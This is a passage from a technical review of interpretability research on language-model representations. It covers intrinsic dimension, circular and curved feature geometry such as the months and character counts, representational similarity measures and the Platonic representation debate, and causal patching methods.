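In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), Joshi, Bhatt and Modi estimated intrinsic dimension at the last token of multiple-choice questions in 28 open models. The estimates were mostly between 5 and 37, although the vectors had 768 to 4,096 entries. In the outputs of the MLP blocks, the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. In the residual stream, it changed more gradually. On science questions, the accuracy of answers read out from intermediate layers rose most sharply after the peak. The team suggests that the model compresses its representation as it settles on an answer, but calls the evidence correlational.

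*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports a different profile, a "universal hourglass pattern", in six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It puts the intrinsic dimension at 1 to 3 percent of the number of coordinates in the vector.

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates do not measure intrinsic dimension. Each layer can stretch the distance between two points only by a limited factor. Such a map can bend a sheet or flatten it into a line, but it can't turn a sheet into a solid, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network that researchers have examined, including the three language models in their study. The proof also rules out the usual defence, that the estimates are too low but still comparable between layers. For language models, the strict definition isn't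 useful either, because a finite set of possible prompts gives a finite set of points, whose dimension is zero.

They then looked for what drives the estimates. In the early layers, hidden states move apart, and distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so the ratios shrink towards 1 and the estimate rises. The estimate closely tracks the entropy of the variance across principal components, which is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few dominate. The hump in the middle layers may therefore be a real, repeatable change in how the variance is spread, and the proof counts only against calling it a change in the dimension of a manifold.

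The estimated dimension of a model's representations also depends on the choice of texts. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B's representations of texts ending in nouns with those of texts ending in prepositions. Nouns had the higher estimated dimension in a sample with more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 of each and 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension. The first result may therefore reflect the larger number of different nouns rather than their richer meanings.

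Counting neighbours explains the change. The team used GRIDE, a relative of TwoNN that compares the distances to a point's k-th and (k/2)-th nearest neighbours. Hidden states for the same word cluster together. With 400 texts per word and k = 128, both neighbours usually belong to the same word, so the estimate describes how one word varies with its context. With four texts per word, both neighbours must belong to other words, so it describes the vocabulary. For N texts, the change begins when the number of different words reaches N/k, which is about 78 words for 10,000 texts and k = 128. Curves for values of k from 16 to 512 fell onto a single line when the team plotted them against k divided by the number of texts per word, with no fitted parameters.

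Intrinsic dimension is a poor test of whether a model represents the months as a circle. If a researcher collects 1,000 sentences for each month, the two nearest neighbours of an August sentence will nearly always be other August sentences. TwoNN estimates dimension from the distances to those two neighbours, so it will measure how August varies with context, regardless of whether the months form a circle, a line or a shapeless cluster.

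### Years and character counts

Other properties form open curves. Modell recorded Llama 2-7b's hidden states for the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. An ordinary probe looks for the direction that best predicts the release year z. Modell's probe also chooses what to predict, by finding the smooth functions f of the year that minimise the average of

(f(z) − w·h − b)².

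Each function must have an average of zero and a variance of one, which rules out constant functions, and must be uncorrelated with the functions already found. If the years lay evenly along a straight line, only the year itself would be predictable. Modell found several predictable functions, some of which the hidden states encoded more precisely than the year. The years therefore lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, and different directions roughly separate the decades.

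*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of such a curve, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to track the number of characters since the last one, although its input consists of tokens. The team removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

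A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5 percent of the variance. But when the team averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and capturing 95 percent of their variance took six principal components. The cosine similarity between averages was high for nearby counts, negative for counts somewhat farther apart, and positive again for counts farther apart still.

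Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise. Placing 150 clearly separated counts on a straight line would require some extremely long vectors. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. In a simulation, the team confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions, pulled each towards its six nearest neighbours on either side and pushed it away from the rest. The points formed the same kind of ripples. The ripples therefore seem to come from packing many ordered values into few dimensions, and not necessarily from counting characters.

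A curve drawn through averages also doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states on the ring of weekdays, with little of significance in between. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the opposite for colours and temperatures, where moving a hidden state along the curve changed the output smoothly.

### Where the circle of months comes from

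Karkada and colleagues explain the circle without assuming that the model ever calculates with months. Simple word embeddings approximate a large table M, in which the entry for words i and j is roughly

log(P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))).

This measures how much more often the two words appear near each other than chance would predict. The principal components of the embeddings come from the table's leading eigenvectors, the patterns that are only rescaled when multiplied by the table.

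Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the number of months t between them, and call it c(t). Each row of the monthly part of the table is then the row above, shifted by one place. Multiply this table by a wave with k cycles per year, whose value for month j is cos(2πkj/12):

Σ c(t) cos(2πk(j + t)/12) = [Σ c(t) cos(2πkt/12)] × cos(2πkj/12).

The sum runs over all twelve values of t, and the sine terms cancel because c(t) is the same forwards and backwards. The result is the original wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. So is the matching sine wave. The frequency with which two months appear together falls gradually with their distance in the calendar, so the slowest wave (k = 1) has the largest multiplier once centring has removed the constant. Its cosine and sine are the first two coordinates, so the months lie on a circle. Historical years don't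 wrap around, so their waves do not complete a whole number of cycles and the curve stays open.

The team tested the explanation by removing all co-occurrences between months from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. (The plot left out May, which is also a common verb.) This is probably because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", so these words link the months indirectly. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

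The result rules out the simplest account, in which the circle depends on texts that mention two months together. The result also depends on compression. Embeddings with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited table exactly, including its gaps, but embeddings with fewer dimensions keep only the strongest patterns. Those patterns involve so many words that removing 144 entries hardly changes them.

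The theory is about word embeddings, but language models do more than reproduce co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of a language model's vectors for the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain.

Different arrangements of directions can also produce a circle in a PCA plot. Suppose that all twelve months have directions at right angles to one another, but texts about December also weakly activate the direction for January. PCA can then show a ring even though the directions don't form one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) demonstrates this effect with a sparse autoencoder. It applies PCA only to the activation strengths of selected entries, ignoring their directions, and still obtains curved shapes. The researchers chose the entries by exploring the data,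 so the demonstration shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

### Waves in any smooth data

Neuroscientists have met a similar problem. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Shinn from the same year, which showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that change smoothly or are shifted copies of one another, even if the signals themselves don't oscillate. Plots of one such component against another often form shapes that look meaningful.

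The cause is essentially the one in Karkada and colleagues' proof. When the similarity between two points depends only on how far apart they are in time, space or the calendar, waves are the natural eigenvectors. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link between principal components and waves for physical systems that look the same from every position on a grid. The mathematics that explains the circle of months therefore also shows that few conditions are needed to produce such a circle.

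Even a random walk produces these waves. Suppose the vector for 1950 is random and each later year's vector is the previous year's plus a small random step. With many steps and many dimensions, the first principal component will hold about 61 percent of the variance and the second about 15 percent. Plotting the two against each other will give an arch. A similar arch in a model's vectors for years shows little more than that neighbouring years have similar vectors.

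Shuffling the labels tests whether they are related to the geometry, but it can't establish a particular shape. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) fits a proposed shape, such as a circle or a semicircle, to hidden states and measures how badly the distances match. The fit became much worse when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the method does not produce a circle from arbitrary data. But a random walk labelled by year would also pass this control, because shuffling the years destroys their order. Testing for a particular shape requires a comparison with other smooth curves, such as random walks with the same number of points.

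### Geometric predictions that can fail

In almost any smooth, ordered data, neighbouring values lie close together, a few components account for most of the variance, and those components look like waves. A linear probe also tends to predict the value well, because it can add waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that for properties with one underlying coordinate, the squared error of the best linear probe falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. This is how a probe can reach an R² of 0.985 on a curve that winds through six dimensions.

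A closed ring is a riskier prediction because a random walk is unlikely to return to its starting point. Researchers can test for a ring by checking whether December is about as close to January as other neighbouring months are to each other. Persistent homology, a method from topology, tests for a ring without requiring them to choose a plane. It connects all points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records the range over which a hole in the middle remains. *Context Is King* uses it alongside a probe, a measure of flatness and the models' answers to check for a ring whose order was specified in the prompt. Across eight models, those with a clearer ring were also better at naming neighbours on it, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Agreement between several measures makes it less likely that the result comes from a fault in one of them, but they could all be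 detecting a ring that the model doesn't use.

Predictions about size can fail as well. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the time between two months, Karkada and colleagues' formula gives the wave with n cycles per year a variance proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²n²),

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. Whatever the value of σ, the wave with two cycles then has more than a quarter of the variance of the wave with one. The months should therefore wobble noticeably out of the plane of the circle, and a perfectly flat ring would count against this version of the theory.

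None of these predictions is about how the model adds. If Llama-3.1-8B added months by moving around their circle, there should be a twelve-month circle where the addition takes place, and crossing the end of the year should be no harder than any other step. Feucht and colleagues found no such circle at layer 18, but probes trained on ordinary sums found circles there with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the sums 4 and 14 have the same position because their last digits match. The model answered 82 percent of the month questions correctly for offsets of up to a year, and most of its errors were on questions that ran past December. Those errors alone could have other causes, but together with the missing circle they fit the patching results, which indicate that the model uses ordinary addition.

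The inference from shape to mechanism held up much better for the character counts, because the team also examined the weights that process the curve. The model represents the line width on a second curve, which is only weakly aligned with the first in the residual stream (cosines of at most about 0.25). One attention head, a component of the attention block with its own weights, rotates the two curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore responds when the end of the line is near. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

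The geometry also led to a successful prediction. The first head's output was nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, and lay almost along a straight line. The team inferred that other heads must add the missing curvature, and found heads that respond at other distances from the end of the line. When they erased the six-dimensional space that contains the character counts, the model's predictions got clearly worse only where the next token was a line break.

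## When do two models represent things in the same way?

If Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B both place the months on a circle, researchers can test whether they represent the months in the same way. This requires a score for how similar two sets of hidden states are. Several such scores exist, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. Since 2024, researchers have used them to argue over whether models become more alike as they become more capable. Much of the argument has been about what scores two models get when they have nothing in common.

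### Comparing relations instead of coordinates

The 500th entry of a hidden state in Llama has no counterpart in Mistral. Models can differ in width, and even two networks of the same design end up with different neurons in different places if they start training from different random weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show how much the numbers can change without affecting what a network does. Suppose a layer produces the vectors X, one row per input, and the next layer multiplies them by its weights W. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any matrix that has an inverse, the product is

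(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW,

so the output stays the same although every number in the hidden states may have changed.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores all changes of this kind gives every representation the same score when the vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs. With twelve monthly averages of 4,096 entries each, a slightly noisy circle would get the same score as twelve random points.

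They recommend measures that ignore only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. These transformations preserve the relative distances between inputs, so a researcher can work out the relations among the inputs within each model and compare only those relations across models. For example, the twelve months form 66 pairs, so each model's representations of the months can be summarised as a table of 66 distances, whatever the model's width.

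Neuroscientists developed one such measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), for brain recordings. It ranks all pairs of inputs by their distance in each model and correlates the two rankings:

RSA = rank correlation of D_A(i, j) with D_B(i, j) over all pairs of inputs,

where D_A(i, j) is the distance between inputs i and j in model A. RSA ignores how large the distances are, as long as they come in the same order.

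Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, uses dot products. After centring, let K_A(i, j) be the dot product of model A's vectors for inputs i and j. Then

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²),

where the sums run over all i and j, including i = j. CKA lies between 0 and 1. It depends on sizes as well as order, so the few directions with the most variance dominate it, and it largely ignores the rest.

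Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the k inputs closest to each input. If N_A(i) is this set for input i in model A, then

overlap = average over i of (number of inputs in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) / k.

It ignores the distances themselves and the arrangement of everything outside the neighbour sets.

Suppose model A spaces the months evenly round a circle, and model B spaces them evenly along a straight line from January to December. If we compare each month's two nearest neighbours (k = 2), ten months have the same two in both models, and January and December each keep one of theirs. The average overlap is 11/12, or 0.92, while RSA is 0.68 and CKA is 0.44. The claim about the circle depends on whether December is next to January, but changing that has little effect on the neighbour overlap.

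### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene. The team argued that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the best representation.

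"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those which did well on many tasks had more similar representations than those which did badly. It then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image and its caption, it measured the overlap between the image's 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model, using the pair of layers that matched best. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

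### How width and depth inflate a score

A similarity score means little unless we know what score two unrelated representations would get. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) worked out this baseline for the common measures and found that some of them inflate the scores of large models.

The expected neighbour overlap between two unrelated models is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of neighbours compared. If the models are unrelated, the k neighbours of an input in the second model are a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs, so each has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among the k neighbours in the first. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is 10/1,023, or just under 1 percent. This chance level depends only on k and n, which the researcher chooses, so it is the same for every pair of models.

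The chance level of CKA rises with the models' width. If each of n inputs is represented by d independent random numbers, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models of width 256 would have a CKA of about 0.20, and two of width 4,096 about 0.80. In high dimensions, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and lie nearly at right angles to one another. Both tables of dot products then have large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere, so the tables look alike. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and Gröger and colleagues found that its chance level stays near zero.

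Searching over layers adds a second bias because it involves multiple comparisons. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,024 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1 for the four pairs in two-layer models. Real layers are not independent, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

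To remove both biases, Gröger and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random caption, which leaves the geometry inside each model untouched. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, repeat the whole search, and record the best score. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. With exactly 200, and a significance level of 5 percent, the threshold is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order, counting the real one. The calibrated score is then

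(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score does not exceed the threshold. A perfect match still scores 1.

The team applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but barely changed the correlation for neighbour overlap, which went from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The distances between neighbours did not match either.

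All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance by both kinds of measure, so the result is evidence only against the claim that the overall arrangement grows more similar.

### What happens with more inputs

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about 1 percent of the sample. In such a small collection, the nearest image to a photograph of a car may be only vaguely related, because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, a vision model may pick out a car in the same pose while a language model picks out a caption about the same make of car, so their nearest neighbours differ even though both are sensible.

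The team compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. With 1,024 pairs, the models shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million pairs, the figure fell to 0.8 percent. This is still more than 10,000 times the chance level, but identical representations would share all their neighbours at any sample size. When the team instead set the number of neighbours to 1 percent of the sample, the overlap stayed stable as the sample grew. Two language models, or two vision models, still shared 35 to 62 percent of their neighbours in the larger samples, so a larger sample doesn't eliminate every match.

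Whether overlap grew with capability also depended on k, the number of nearest neighbours compared. Among a million pairs, better language models no longer had more overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they still did when k was 1 percent of the sample. Even in the original set-up, recent language models did not follow the trend when Koepke and colleagues measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

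One possible explanation is that captions leave out most of what a picture shows. The researchers therefore had Google's Gemini write longer descriptions of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. Similarity between vision and language models rose until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off below the similarity between two vision models. Within a category, six language models ordered the descriptions by similarity in nearly the same way, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the fine detail was not just noise. Language models thus share a fine structure with one another that they do not share with vision models.

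### Spanning trees and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the contrast Gröger and colleagues found could come from either of two differences between neighbour overlap and CKA. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them.

To separate them, You et al. used a measure that is global but ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. For n inputs, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models were more similar than chance on this measure too, and larger models generally scored higher. Across the pairs, the rank correlation between this measure and neighbour overlap was 0.968.

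They then gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as its lengths in the two models diverge:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A) − log(length in B)| / τ),

after putting the two models' distances on a common scale. A small τ makes the requirement strict. At τ = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by about 10 percent has a weight of 0.37, and the spanning-tree score kept 34.9 percent of its original value. At τ = 0.01 it kept 5.5 percent. The figures for neighbour overlap were similar, at 39.2 and 5.8 percent. Some fall is inevitable, because the weights can only lower the score. The more informative result is that the growth with model size also faded as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

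The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models. The tree score is therefore largely neighbour overlap with k = 1, which would explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93 percent of the pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with model size. They preregistered their rule for classing the tree score as mostly neighbour overlap, but concede that two of its conditions hold almost automatically.

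### The lattice hypothesis and the LLaMA-1 reversal

Shi and colleagues argue that the earlier studies disagree because they apply criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. If all distances match, so does their order, and if their order matches, so do the neighbour sets and spanning trees. The reverse does not hold, and matching neighbour sets do not guarantee matching spanning trees, or vice versa. The criteria therefore form a branching order, called a lattice. Under the lattice representation hypothesis, the similarity between two models consists of the criteria they meet, and their training determines which ones they meet reliably.

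The first part is close to a definition, so it is useful only to the extent that it explains particular conflicts. It fits the dispute over sample size. When the number of neighbours, k, is fixed, neighbour overlap in a larger sample tests similarity at a finer scale. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap that Koepke and colleagues saw to this change of scale. Koepke and colleagues describe the fall in much the same way, so the two groups disagree less about the facts than about what counts as convergence. In Shi and colleagues' measurements, each doubling of the sample cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, between two vision models by about 14 percent, and between language models that differed only in their random starting weights by less than 1 percent. A preregistered test with sentence encoders, another kind of language model,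 confirmed that the overlap stays nearly constant when k is a fixed share of the sample.

Their main objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the search over layers. For CKA, the average score after shuffling is exactly

√(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1),

where P is a layer's effective dimension. P is 100 if the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. When a researcher calibrates the best score over all layers, the threshold lies near the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which need not be the pair with the best real score. One layer with a high effective dimension can therefore lower the calibrated score of the whole model.

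Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10. Its calibrated score is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. A larger model with a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30 gets 0.10/0.70, or 0.14. The larger model has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score. The calibration still correctly tests whether each model's similarity is above chance, but comparing the sizes of calibrated scores is riskier.

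Shi and colleagues found something similar with LLaMA-1, a family of Meta language models. For versions from 7 to 30 billion parameters, the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. They had used the features of the single models to forecast a drop of at least 0.10, and had recorded that forecast before computing any scores that involved the new models. But they ran no confirmatory test on LLaMA-1. With only three sizes, the models would fall into perfect order by chance one time in six, so no p-value here can be below 1/6.

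Other results count against a simple version of their explanation. They had also predicted that the trend would stay positive on LLaMA-1 if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum. Instead it was −0.88, so calibrating after the search cannot be the only cause of the reversal. The one preregistered confirmatory test of a lost trend used Pythia, a family with more sizes, and it failed because the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. This fits the theory in hindsight, since Pythia's raw scores grew about four times as fast as its thresholds. In two further families, calibration reduced the correlation more, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, though they explained the BLOOMZ result only after seeing it.

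The two groups also report different results for a version of CKA whose formula corrects for chance. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so by Shi and colleagues' account, calibration should not change its trend. In their data, the trend moved by 0.06 or less, but Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced it from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues' mechanism doesn't explain this discrepancy, which may arise because Gröger and colleagues measured trends differently and across several model families at once.

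When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement remains an open question. The result also depended on how they prepared the vectors. Huh and colleagues' method clips extreme values, then scales every vector to the same length. With this method, similarity at the middle layer of BLOOMZ rose with model size, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the clipping, similarity fell as model size increased, with trends of −1.00 and −0.92.

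### Fixing the comparison in advance

These reversals happened with the same models and captions, so a researcher who tries several measures, layer rules and ways of preparing the vectors can find support for almost any trend. The plan has to specify these choices beforehand, along with the number of inputs, the value of k and the null control.

Researchers should choose a similarity measure that fits the claim they are testing. Neighbour overlap suits claims about which inputs the models group together. Computing it for several numbers of neighbours, k, each expressed as a fraction of the sample size, shows whether the match is coarse or fine. Claims about shape need a measure that depends on long distances as well as short ones. The simplest way to choose which layers to compare is to fix the depth in advance. If researchers have to search across layers for a match, they should report the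 raw score and the threshold as well as the calibrated score.

Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, avoids differences in width and depth. But the effective dimension can change during training, and the chance level of CKA changes with it. When comparing layers of the same model, a high score between neighbouring layers is expected because they share a residual stream.

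A low score does not show that two models compute different things. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear networks to reproduce their input. With unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, both networks in a pair reached equally good solutions, but none of the 500 pairs met the preset criteria for matching neighbours, distances or CKA. With a penalty on large weights, the pairs matched reliably. The networks trained without the penalty had still learned the same function, and the matrix A from the start of this section explains why their representations did not match.

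A high similarity score also doesn't show what the shared representation stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that measures based on how representations vary together cannot determine this. For example, if two models both represent the months as a circle, the circle could stand for the calendar or for the seasonal words that appear near the names of months in ordinary text.

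To compare how two models represent the months, a researcher could average each model's hidden states over many sentences per month and apply RSA to the averages, since RSA is sensitive to the missing link between December and January. The researcher would choose the layers using half of the sentences and compute the score on the other half. Shuffling the month names in one model gives the chance level, and comparing two halves of the sentences within one model gives a realistic upper limit for the score. The most demanding comparison is with the simple word embeddings in which Karkada and colleagues found the same circle. If Llama and Mistral match each other no better than they match those embeddings, the shared circle is evidence that they learned from similar text, but not that they have anything else in common.

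## Does the model use what has been found?

Llama, Mistral and simple word embeddings all arrange the months in a circle, but word embeddings don't add months. GPT-2 has the circle too, yet when Engels and colleagues gave it 144 questions such as "Four months from January is", it answered only 10 correctly, about as many as by guessing. A model can therefore have the circle without being able to do the task. To find out whether a model uses its circle, researchers have to change the hidden state during a run and compare the new answer with the one they predicted beforehand.

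### Four ways to change a hidden state

Ablation removes part of a hidden state. If d is a direction of length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·d) d

removes whatever h contains along d. Researchers often set that part to its average over many inputs instead of zero, because zero may be a value the model never produces. They can ablate neurons or whole blocks in the same way. If the model needs what they removed, its performance should fall.

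Steering adds a fixed vector d, scaled by a strength α, to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αd. The claim being tested predicts which way the output should shift and by how much.

Whole-state patching replaces a hidden state with one that the model computed on another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "two months after April" and records the hidden state at "April" in one layer. The researcher then runs the model on "two months after January", replaces the hidden state at "January" in that layer with the recorded one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the hidden state carries the month, the answer should change from March to June. Researchers usually measure the change in log odds (the score of "June" minus the score of "March") because it can reveal shifts too small to change the answer.

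An edit at the month's own position comes too late once the model has copied the month to the end of the question, which happened at layers 15 to 17 in the experiments of Engels and colleagues. The hidden state at "April" may also carry the offset, because "April" comes after "two" in the source question. The researcher can check this by taking the hidden state from "five months after April" instead. The answer will still be June if only the month moves, but September if the offset moves with it.

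Subspace patching replaces only part of the hidden state:

h′ = h(base) + P Pᵀ (h(source) − h(base)).

The columns of P are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. For the circle there are two, which span its plane. Multiplying by P Pᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in that plane, so everything else stays as it was in the January question. Patching only that part tests the claim about the circle itself, while patching the whole state tests only whether the month is somewhere in the 4,096 numbers. Researchers can choose the directions in many ways, for example from the coordinates of a Jacobian lens.

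### An early test of the circle

Engels and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly and Mistral answered 125. Both did worse on the 49 weekday questions, where Llama answered 29 correctly and Mistral answered 31.

The team reduced the hidden states at the month's position to five principal components and fitted a probe that maps these onto a circle, with 30 degrees between neighbouring months. To turn January into April, they placed the hidden state at April's ideal position on the circle, which they calculated from the label, not from a recorded state. They set everything else in the hidden state to its average over all the questions, in case the model could also read the month from there. They repeated this for every question and every alternative month or weekday, making 1,584 edits for months and 294 for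 weekdays.

In early layers, this edit had almost as much effect as replacing the whole hidden state, and usually more than replacing all five components with recorded ones. For Mistral's weekdays at layer 8, it put the target answer ahead of the original answer by an average of 2.58 points of log odds. The team then tried a plane it had found earlier with a sparse autoencoder, without using these questions, and the target answer led by 2.01. At layer 6, the same plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 left the two answers about level. The team also moved Mistral's layer-5 state to 100 angles at distances of up to twice the circle's radius, and concluded that the angle encodes the weekday.

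This is good evidence, especially for weekdays, that the early layers carry the weekday or month in the plane of the circle. But it doesn't show that the model adds by moving round the circle. Any method of adding months needs the starting month as an input, so if the model is adding two months, replacing January with April should give June whether it rotates a point or computes 4 + 2.

To test which of these methods Llama-3.1-8B uses, Feucht and colleagues patched from sums into month questions and also from month questions into sums. In the second case, if the model handles "six months after August" by adding 8 and 6, inserting the relevant part of its layer-18 state into a plain sum should make it answer 14. If it has instead moved round the circle to February, there is no 14 to transfer. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting those in which it added an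 extra 100 and answered 114 instead of 14, for example. The patch never made a month more likely. States for 9 and 21 also gave different answers, although both sums stand for September. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", the patch produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to come from converting the sum into a month.

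### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for making such tests systematic. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables: here the month's number M, the offset K, their sum S = M + K, and the month that S stands for. The researcher then assigns each variable to a part of the hidden states. The network implements the algorithm, at least on the tested inputs, if patching that part changes the output in the same way as changing the variable changes the algorithm's result. The score is

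interchange-intervention accuracy = patches after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all patches.

For example, inserting M from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100 percent makes the algorithm a faithful description of the network under the interventions performed. The score does not guarantee that the description holds under other interventions.

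Researchers rarely know in advance which part of the hidden state holds a variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this from training pairs. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts the directions in P until patching them produces the algorithm's answer as reliably as possible. Researchers then measure interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs. When Feucht and colleagues applied DAS to calendar months, eight directions worked best. At the last token, they could swap the starting month with nearly 100 percent accuracy just before the layer 18 MLP, but accuracy was about 80 points lower just after it. From there on, they could swap the answer instead. This places the addition in that MLP but doesn't show what kind of addition it is.

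Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing everything that it treats as interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that the output of layer 18 at the last token matters only through the sum. The researcher can then replace that output for "six months after August" with the one for "nine months after May", since both sums are 14. Anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant gets a replacement from a random question. The prediction is that the model will perform as well as before, and the score is

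share of performance recovered = (L(random) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(random) − L(model)).

L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. L(random) is the loss when the model's outputs are matched with the wrong questions. If the loss is 2.5 for random, 0.74 for scrubbed and 0.3 for the intact model, the score is (2.5 − 0.74)/(2.5 − 0.3) = 1.76/2.2, or 80 percent.

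Causal scrubbing doesn't require learning any directions, but an uninformative hypothesis can score highly. Under the hypothesis that every detail matters, the researcher has nothing to replace, so the score is 100 percent. The method can also fail to distinguish two specific hypotheses. Replacing a 14 with a 2 should leave the answer at February whether layer 18 holds the sum or the month, so both hypotheses would pass. Patching into plain addition can distinguish them, because 14 and 2 are different answers there.

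### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a subspace patch can produce exactly the predicted answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

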